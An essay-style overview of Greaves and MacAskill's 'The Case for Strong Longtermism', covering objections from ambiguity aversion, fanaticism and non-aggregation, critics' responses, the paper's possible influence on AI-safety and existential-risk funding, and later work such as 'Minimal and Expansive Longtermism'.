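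Some philosophers think that nobody should have precise probabilities when the evidence is this thin. They represent a person's outlook by a set of probability and value assignments, and they call one option better than another only if it comes out ahead on every assignment in the set. So if even one assignment puts AI safety below bednets, strong longtermism is not determinately true. Greaves and MacAskill doubt that any reasonable set includes the 0.001 figure, but they admit that this is less clear than their claim about precise probabilities. This is their weakest reply, because a set is meant to include the assignments that the evidence cannot rule out. But even if the set did include that figure, bednets would not count as better unless they came out ahead on every assignment too.

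Ambiguity aversion is a preference for known odds. If one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls and another holds red and black balls in unknown proportion, many people prefer to bet on the first urn, whichever colour they have to pick. Bednets resemble the first urn because their effects have been measured. In 2019 Greaves and MacAskill replied that bednets have ambiguous long-run consequences too. In 2021 they dropped that reply and developed a distinction they had only mentioned before, between ambiguity about how the world will go and ambiguity about one's own contribution.

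Suppose you will receive $100 if a ball drawn from the unknown urn is red. Adding a matching bet on black from the same urn guarantees you $100. The new bet is ambiguous on its own, but it removes all the ambiguity from your situation. Greaves and MacAskill argue that an altruist should care about ambiguity in the overall situation rather than in a single bet. Published estimates of near-term extinction risk already range from around 1% to 50%, and they see no reason why pandemic preparedness should make that ambiguity worse. This is a good reply. Their further claim that ambiguity aversion is irrational is less conclusive, since they cite philosophers who defend such aversion.

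*Expected Utility and the Case Against Strong Longtermism [Technical]* (2020), a blog post, gives another reason to doubt that ambiguity aversion would help the critics. The best-known rule for ambiguity-averse choice, from the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler, is to judge each option by the most pessimistic of the available probabilities and choose the one that does best. Someone who followed this rule would probably still try to improve the far future, concentrating on preventing long-term suffering.

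### Tiny chances of enormous gains

Suppose you can either save a thousand people for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10^18). The gamble saves a million lives in expectation, a thousand times more, but it will almost certainly save no one, and the thousand will die. A theory is fanatical if it requires you to gamble whenever the prize is large enough, however small the chance. Greaves and MacAskill regard fanaticism as one of the most plausible ways for their argument to fail.

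In 2019 Greaves and MacAskill treated the contrast between likely modest gains and unlikely huge ones as a matter of risk aversion. People who are risk averse about how the world goes should care more about avoiding catastrophe, which supports longtermism. People who are risk averse about the difference they personally make will tend to favour bednets, but Greaves and MacAskill thought this attitude inappropriate for an altruist, and thought that only an extreme form of it would put bednets ahead. These replies do not settle whether a one-in-a-trillion chance should count at full weight.

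The main reply in 2021, from the philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, uses a series of gambles that might start with saving a thousand lives for certain. Each later gamble has a slightly smaller chance of success, say 1% smaller, but a far larger prize, so it looks better than the one before. After about 2,750 steps, the chance of success is one in a trillion. If every step is an improvement, and "better than" carries over from step to step, the final gamble is better than saving the thousand lives for certain.

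To avoid that conclusion, one must hold that somewhere in the series no increase in the prize, however vast, makes up for a slight drop in the odds. Beckstead and Thomas call this attitude timid. They show that it leads to extreme risk aversion in some cases, and that it makes the ranking of options depend on parts of the world those options cannot affect. Greaves and MacAskill say only that these consequences of rejecting fanaticism might be too serious to accept.

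They also argue that society's odds of averting a catastrophe are not tiny. Cycling 35 miles or driving 500 carries a one-in-a-million risk of death, and nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a helmet or a seatbelt. They estimate that $1 billion of AI safety spending would cut the risk of catastrophe by one in 100,000. But this reply depends on the AI safety estimate, which has the least evidence behind it and is the only one of their quantified estimates above one in a million. The pandemic programme falls short by a factor of about two, and further asteroid detection by a factor of 300,000.

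Greaves and MacAskill concede that the odds may be too small for an individual donor. In their example, a donor gives $10,000 to a $10 billion programme that cuts extinction risk by one in 100,000, and they put the donor's share of that reduction at one in ten billion. It should be one in 100 billion, because $10,000 is a millionth of $10 billion. Their figure would be right for a $1 billion programme, the sum in their AI estimate. The error doesn't affect their reasoning, since both odds are far below any that people ordinarily act on. The closest everyday case they find is wearing a seatbelt on a one-mile drive, which cuts the risk of death by about one in a billion.

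A $1 billion programme can consist of 100,000 donations of $10,000, and it would be odd if the programme were worthwhile while every donation was a fanatical gamble. Greaves and MacAskill trust the intuition that the programme is worthwhile for society, and distrust intuitions about very low probabilities, which psychological research has found unreliable. A critic could just as well keep the intuition about the thousand certain lives and give up the one about society.

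### From the better option to a duty

An option can be better without anyone having a duty to choose it. Ordinary morality includes constraints, such as the rule against torture, and prerogatives, such as permission to put one's own child first. Both versions reach the deontic thesis through a "stakes-sensitivity argument" that these matter less as the stakes rise. For example, few people agree with Kant that one may not lie even to save a friend's life, and wartime can require sacrifices that would be optional in peace.

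The moral premise changed most. In 2019 Greaves and MacAskill held that when the stakes are very high, constraints and prerogatives "tend to be outweighed", so that one ought to do whatever is best. The 2021 premise applies to high-stakes choices only when no serious constraint is involved and the personal sacrifice is comparatively minor, and even then it requires only a near-best option. Someone who believes that torture is always wrong can therefore accept the 2021 premise.

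The revised argument therefore needs a stronger factual premise. The 2019 premise was that the best long-run options are enormously better than the best short-run ones. The 2021 version adds that today's most important decisions involve no serious constraints and call for only minor sacrifices. This is easy to believe of a donor who has already set money aside and is choosing between charities, but harder to believe when the question is how much to give, or how much a society should divert from its living members. Greaves and MacAskill admit that these cases are less clear, but they think that if there is a limit to the sacrifice morality can require, rich countries and most of their people are nowhere near it.

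Part of this was already in the 2019 text. Greaves and MacAskill answered people who believe in absolute prerogatives by pointing out that the choice is usually about a career or spare income, not one's own life or one's child's. The revision makes that reply part of the premises.

In a new footnote, Greaves and MacAskill ask whether their argument could justify atrocities such as the use of the guillotine. They think it could not, because constraints against such acts are close to absolute and there is almost always another way to achieve a similar long-run good. France, they say, could have become a liberal democracy without the Reign of Terror. The claim about other ways is a historical generalisation, and a zealot could dispute it in any given case. Their reply therefore depends mainly on the near-absolute constraint, but readers have to supply that themselves, because the argument doesn't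 cover decisions in which a serious constraint applies.

### Many small claims against a few large ones

Non-aggregationists object to the way longtermists add up benefits, because they hold that no number of trivial benefits can outweigh a large benefit to one person. Long-term projects typically give each future person a very small chance of a benefit, so these projects may count for little. In 2019 Greaves and MacAskill argued that this objection does not undermine the axiological thesis, because non-aggregationism as a theory of value produces cycles, in which A is better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. The objection still threatens longtermism if non-aggregationism is taken as a theory of duty.

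Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong Longtermism and the Challenge from Anti-Aggregative Moral Views*, presses the objection against the 2019 version. In one of his cases, Sarah can give $1 million to GiveDirectly, which makes cash transfers to extremely poor families, or to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which does research on AI. The transfers would certainly help about a thousand households, while the research has a tiny chance of helping a vast number of future people. Heikkinen argues that the families have the stronger individual claims, so Sarah should help them even if the research does more good in expectation. But Greaves and MacAskill's case depends on the expected good being greater by an overwhelming margin, which Heikkinen excludes from his example in a footnote because he thinks any plausible view must let large enough numbers outweigh stronger individual claims.

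Curran (2022), in *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk*, answers the 2021 version with a more detailed case. Arthur can pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients, or he can fund AI research that halves a one-in-a-million risk of a catastrophe killing 100 million people. The research saves 50 lives in expectation, but it improves each person's chance of survival by only 1 in 2 million. Curran compares each person's claim to the research to a passer-by's reason not to cross a road to help a choking child when there is a very small risk that a car will hit the passer-by.

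In a catastrophe, the 100 million people all die together or none of them does, so Arthur can be almost certain that the research will save nobody. He therefore cannot justify ten deaths by pointing to fifty others he expects to prevent. If the 100 million faced independent risks, the research could be expected to prevent about fifty deaths, and Arthur could truthfully reply that people will die if he does not fund it, even if we cannot say who. This argument is Curran's strongest, because it applies to extinction risk in particular.

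In both versions Greaves and MacAskill reply that such reasoning would also rule out some clear duties. A Briton who fights in the Second World War, or a citizen who votes, gives each other person only a tiny expected benefit, yet in at least some such cases there is clearly a duty to act. They reply similarly to people who deny that we can have weighty duties to those whose existence depends on our choices. Climate policy, they point out, also changes who will be born, and governments clearly ought to fight climate change.

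Heikkinen answers that the more plausible views do let small benefits count, except when they compete with something much weightier. You should vote, but not if voting means leaving someone to die. In 2021 Greaves and MacAskill concede part of this. In a footnote prompted by an anonymous referee, they note that none of their examples involves giving up a chance to save many identified people, and that this may be a relevant difference. This is a large concession, because choosing the far future over known patients does mean giving up such a chance.

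The non-aggregationist objection also applies to bednets. Greaves and MacAskill observed in 2019 that it takes many hundreds of nets to save one life, so each recipient gets only a small chance of a large benefit. A consistent non-aggregationist might prefer cash transfers to both nets and AI safety. Curran adds that the same reasoning would probably count against much present-day work on natural disasters, and leaves open whether the conflict is a problem for longtermism or for limits on aggregation.

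### Masrani, Torres and their critics

Masrani's December 2020 essay criticized the 2019 version more broadly. Masrani objects that Shivani's calculation compares invented probabilities with GiveWell's measured ones as if they were equally good evidence. He also argues that the expected size of the future is undefined, because there are infinitely many possible futures and no principled way to assign proportions to them. He thinks good things should come sooner because tomorrow may never arrive. And since there will always be a next thousand years, he thinks strong longtermism permits neglecting living people forever.

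MichaelA replied in 2021 that the paper doesn't use infinities, and that Masrani's argument would rule out forecasts that people make successfully all the time. On timing, Greaves and MacAskill reject only pure time preference, caring less about a benefit merely because it is later. They can still discount a benefit for the chance that nobody will be alive to enjoy it. Both replies seem right. But MichaelA agreed in the comments that it is unclear whether anyone can predict the relevant long-term effects better than chance.

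In response to the objection that the numbers are invented, *Expected Utility and the Case Against Strong Longtermism [Technical]* argues for averaging over uncertain probabilities. According to the post, this uncertainty would defeat longtermism only if the probabilities fell steeply as the possible future grew larger. It accepts Masrani's warning, drawn from Karl Popper, against utopianism.

The 2021 version does not cite Masrani, but several passages are relevant to his essay. The discussion of arbitrariness concerns the quality of the numbers. Masrani had argued that nobody in the year 1200 could have assigned a probability to the internet, and the catch-all possibility is meant for cases like that. Greaves and MacAskill removed the remark about ignoring the first 100 years, and their footnote on atrocities rules out the inference that one may treat living people however one likes. They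 do not discuss whether the expected size of the future is defined, and they still assume a zero rate of pure time preference.

Torres's short book *Were the Great Tragedies of History "Mere Ripples"?* criticises longtermism as Bostrom had formulated it. In *Response to Phil Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'*, Haydn Belfield grants that many of these criticisms are correct but argues that they don't apply to newer formulations, including Ord's and Greaves and MacAskill's. His argument is fair to the 2021 version's account of duty, which leaves serious constraints in place. The paper's account of value is less clearly separate from Bostrom's, since Greaves and MacAskill endorse a form of his claim about minute cuts in risk in both the 2019 and 2021 versions. On the 2021 version's main estimate, cutting risk by one millionth of a percentage point is worth ten quadrillion lives.

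## Influence on longtermist priorities

In the 2021 version, Greaves and MacAskill name organisations that a reader could fund. Their examples for AI include the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, for technical research on making systems do what people intend, and the Centre for the Governance of AI, for policy work that encourages countries and companies to cooperate. They suggest the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, among others, for pandemic preparedness, and the Planetary Society and the B612 Foundation for asteroids. They don't count the long-run effects of bednets, so they leave open the possibility that bednets are also the best way to help the far future, but they think this unlikely.

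Anyone who finds these projects too uncertain can pay for research into what works, or save the money for later. A later government might misuse a national fund for the far future, but Greaves and MacAskill reply that even a 90% chance of misuse over a century is only about 2% a year, while shares and housing returned around 7% a year after inflation between 1870 and 2015. They expect lower returns in future. At 5%, a fund with a 2% annual risk of total loss would still grow about seventeenfold in expectation over a century, but all of that value would come from the 13% chance that it survived.

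Saving money to give later also requires good opportunities to remain. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves and colleagues give the period before advanced AI is widely deployed as an example of when a fund that saves for later should pay out. Donors who think that period has begun therefore have a reason to spend now.

Greaves and MacAskill base their career advice on an analogy with giving. They say that the considerations that favour giving to AI safety over poverty reduction also seem to favour training as an AI safety researcher over training as a development economist. They acknowledge that the two decisions differ but make no separate estimate for careers. One difference is aptitude, since Adam, the graduate in their example, might make a brilliant economist but a mediocre AI researcher. If bednets are a fair stand-in for development economics, AI safety's 4,000-fold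 advantage on the restricted estimate would outweigh almost any difference in talent. With a constant extinction risk of 20% per century, the advantage is less than twofold, and Adam's greater talent for economics could easily outweigh it.

### Who took up the argument

PhilPapers, an index of philosophical research, lists "The Case for Strong Longtermism" and MacAskill's later book *What We Owe the Future* as the "canonical articulations and defences" of longtermism. Barrett and Schmidt, in *Longtermist political philosophy*, cite the 2021 version of the paper as an example of the field's focus on individuals, such as philanthropists deciding where to donate, and propose extending the inquiry to political institutions.

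The paper also reached effective altruists, who try to find the best ways to help others. The Global Priorities Institute began summarising its working papers for readers outside academic philosophy, and Thornley wrote the summary of this one. Another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Possible misconceptions about (strong) longtermism*, sketches the argument and tries to clear up misunderstandings of it. One forum reader of the 2019 version called it one of the two papers they would typically recommend on the philosophy of longtermism, but distinguished this from learning what to prioritise once one accepts longtermism, which is the question a grantmaker faces.

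*The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* addressed that audience more directly. It appeared in 2021 in *The Long View*, a collection on policy, philanthropy and the long-term future that Natalie Cargill, founder of the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy, edited with Tyler John. Greaves and her co-authors kept climate change as a priority, although the 2021 version of the longer paper had dropped it. They also presented asteroid defence as much more cost-effective. They used Jason Matheny's estimate that a $20 billion deflection system could halve a one-in-a-million risk of an extinction-level impact this century. With 10^14 expected future people, that saves 50 million lives at $400 each, a tenth of the cost of saving a life with bednets.

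On the same population figure, the 2021 version implies that further asteroid detection costs about $3.6 million per life, 9,000 times the short essay's estimate. The two estimates concern different projects, and the larger one allows for asteroids already found and for the chance that humanity would survive an impact. Still, a philanthropist who read only the short essay would have thought far more favourably of asteroid defence than Greaves and MacAskill's calculation supports. The advice on AI was the same in both: a £10,000 donation does as much good as saving 10,000 lives, compared with roughly four for the best short-term charities that help people.

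### Did it change what people funded and worked on?

Citations and summaries show that people read the paper, but not that anyone redirected a grant or changed jobs because of it. Grants that match its advice are also weak evidence of its influence, because several of the most important funders and advisers had reached the same conclusions before 2019, often with help from the same people.

Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge earlier arguments for prioritising the long-term future, citing Nick Bostrom's 2003 argument that total utilitarians should maximise the chance that humanity eventually settles space, and Nick Beckstead's 2013 argument that what matters most is doing what is best for humanity's long-term trajectory. They describe their own contribution as making the argument more rigorous, showing that its conclusion follows from a much wider range of moral and empirical views, and adding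 a new argument about duty. If the paper changed decisions, it may have done so mainly among people who had rejected longtermism because they were not utilitarians.

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the only major foundation focused on AI risk, was already committed to that work before the 2021 version existed. Greaves and MacAskill used its spending on AI risk to show how neglected the field was. Open Philanthropy also supported the Global Priorities Institute, so some of the influence may have run from the funder to the philosophers.

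The paper's influence on career advice is just as hard to isolate. 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on how to do good with their careers, now considers the most pressing problems to be mainly those that could arise from AI, which fits the paper's example of Adam. But MacAskill co-founded the charity in 2011, so the advice and the paper share a source. He had at first thought effective altruism meant helping the global poor, until others persuaded him of longtermism. The forum reader who recommended the 2019 version guessed that between 50 and 1,000 people had done serious work to identify the best long-term projects. With a range that wide, even a large influx of new researchers could go unnoticed.

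The FTX Future Fund is the most suggestive example of a possible effect on funding, but its timing can be explained without the paper. The fund opened in February 2022, eight months after the 2021 version came out, to support work on humanity's long-term prospects. It depended largely on cryptocurrency profits and on people who already held these views. Beckstead, who ran it, had been defending its central idea since 2013, and MacAskill advised it. The fund closed in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed.

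Toby Ord's *The Precipice* also makes it harder to infer the paper's influence from timing. Published in 2020, between the paper's two versions, it made the case to general readers for reducing existential risk. A donor who turned to existential risk in 2021 could have been responding to the book, the paper, both, or the COVID-19 pandemic, which had shown how badly prepared the world was.

In *Are longtermist ideas getting harder to find*, a review of the 2025 collection that includes the paper, the reviewer says that the idea of longtermism had never occurred to them until they began reading Beckstead, MacAskill and others. This is evidence that philosophical writing can change someone's outlook, although the reviewer does not single out this paper. A commenter on the review doubts that such ideas are enough to guide action. The commenter says that longtermism becomes useful only with further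 claims, such as reasons not to worry about cluelessness, and that the danger from AI is relevant because advanced systems may plausibly be close. Progress in AI would then be a separate cause of the shift in priorities, because it can persuade people who have never read any philosophy.

"The Case for Strong Longtermism" probably gave an existing programme a stronger philosophical defence. It probably influenced how people justified their choices more than which causes they chose. A record of a grantmaker citing the paper as the reason for a decision would be much better evidence of a larger effect than any rise in spending after 2021.

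### What Greaves and MacAskill argued next

In *What We Owe the Future*, published in August 2022, MacAskill defends the more modest claim that improving humanity's long-term prospects is one of today's key moral priorities. Readers can accept this and still think global poverty matters just as much. MacAskill recommends preventing extinction, strengthening liberal institutions so that moral views can keep developing, and building longtermism as a field of research.

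MacAskill may still have favored the stronger thesis when he argued for the weaker one. A hostile review, *Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth*, reports that he called himself "sympathetic" to the stronger version and speculates that he chose the moderate one for marketing reasons. MacAskill says he wanted to write the case that would have convinced him a decade earlier.

In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Christian Tarsney distinguish what the standard argument for longtermism establishes from what many longtermists seem to believe.

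| | Minimal longtermism | Expansive longtermism |
|---|---|---|
| What improves the far future | Perhaps only direct work on existential risks from technology | A very wide variety of projects |
| Where the far future decides | A few choices about budgets, careers and regulation | Nearly all decisions by nearly everyone |
| How much to spend before the case weakens | Perhaps less than 2% of world output | Possibly more than 50% |

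Greaves and Tarsney think that the expansive view may be true, but that the arguments for it are much more speculative. Extinction is unusual in having an obvious mechanism that makes its effects last. Most other attempts to shape the far future depend on long chains of causes. For instance, Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that faster economic growth would reduce existential risk by shortening the dangerous period before humanity becomes safe. Greaves and Tarsney reply that growth would also bring advanced AI sooner. If the values of powerful governments and companies are improving over time, an earlier arrival would put AI in worse hands. Greaves and Tarsney are more confident that better education and forecasting would reduce risk, but less sure by how much.

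Greaves and Tarsney worry that the label "longtermist" lends the credibility of work on existential risk to projects that have little hope of success. They cite Longview Philanthropy as a funder that uses this broad label. Its website listed longtermism first among its core values in 2021. If reducing technological risk is the only thing that works, a funder would do better to say so than to use the broad label.

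How much to spend in total matters much less for now. World output is roughly $100 trillion a year, so 2% would be $2 trillion, more than 60,000 times what Open Philanthropy was spending on AI risk around 2020. The reviewer of the 2025 collection makes the same point and adds that longtermists can reconsider if spending ever gets that high.

*The Case for Strong Longtermism* is the first chapter after the introduction in *Essays on Longtermism*, the book that Greaves and colleagues edited. The chapter still argues for both an axiological and a deontic thesis. When Greaves and Tarsney cited the forthcoming chapter in January 2023, they quoted its familiar one-line statement of strong longtermism and cited its comparison with bednets and its estimates of the value of reducing existential risk, including the risk from asteroids. The main structure of the 2021 argument had therefore survived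 then, though these citations do not show whether the AI figures or the concessions to critics later changed.

The reviewer classes the chapter as an updated version of ideas already in print, and would not recommend the book as key reading for longtermist decision-makers. The reviewer judged the essays by whether any contained something new that should change what organisations such as Open Philanthropy or 80,000 Hours do. This is one person's verdict, and the test is harsh for a reprint, because an argument that readers have already absorbed will look stale however much it once influenced them. The reviewer's preferred explanation for such books is that they exist to give the field academic credibility.

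In *Better Futures*, a 2025 series of essays, MacAskill considers the possibility that humanity survives but wastes most of its potential. If humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and a surviving civilisation would achieve only 10% of the value it could have, the expected loss from failing to survive is 2% of the value of the best possible future (20% of 10%). The expected loss from falling short after survival is 72% (80% of 90%), which is 36 times larger. Whether the second problem is the better one to work on also depends on whether anyone can do much about it.

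The 2021 version contained part of this idea in its scenario of a dictator who uses AI to entrench a regime, and a footnote mentioned influencing the values on which the world converges. *Better Futures* extends the idea to futures that no one would call a catastrophe. This moves MacAskill towards the expansive side of Greaves and Tarsney's distinction, at least on which projects are worth funding. It also makes their worry about tractability more pressing, since it is harder to explain what would make better values last than what makes extinction last.

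### The far future or people now alive

Greaves and Tarsney note that several writers in 2022, including Scott Alexander and Matthew Yglesias, discussed whether reducing existential risk is a more useful focus than longtermism, even if longtermism is true. Elliott Thornley, who had co-written the short case for strong longtermism, and Carl Shulman later made a related argument in *Essays on Longtermism* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes, without appeal to the far future.

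On the 2021 estimates, a private funder who counts only people now alive would save as many lives per dollar through AI safety as through bednets if the risk of an AI catastrophe this century were about 0.3%. Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figure of 0.1% falls below that threshold, but they report that expert estimates tend to lie between 1% and 10%. At 1%, AI safety saves about three times as many living people per dollar as bednets do. The argument based on people now alive therefore has much less room for error than the argument based on the far future.

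A funder who accepts the higher risk estimates can therefore support AI safety for the sake of people alive today or for the sake of the far future, and it is impossible to tell which from the grants alone. A funder who spends heavily on making a surviving civilisation better probably does care about the far future, because most of the benefits would go to people born long after everyone now alive has died.
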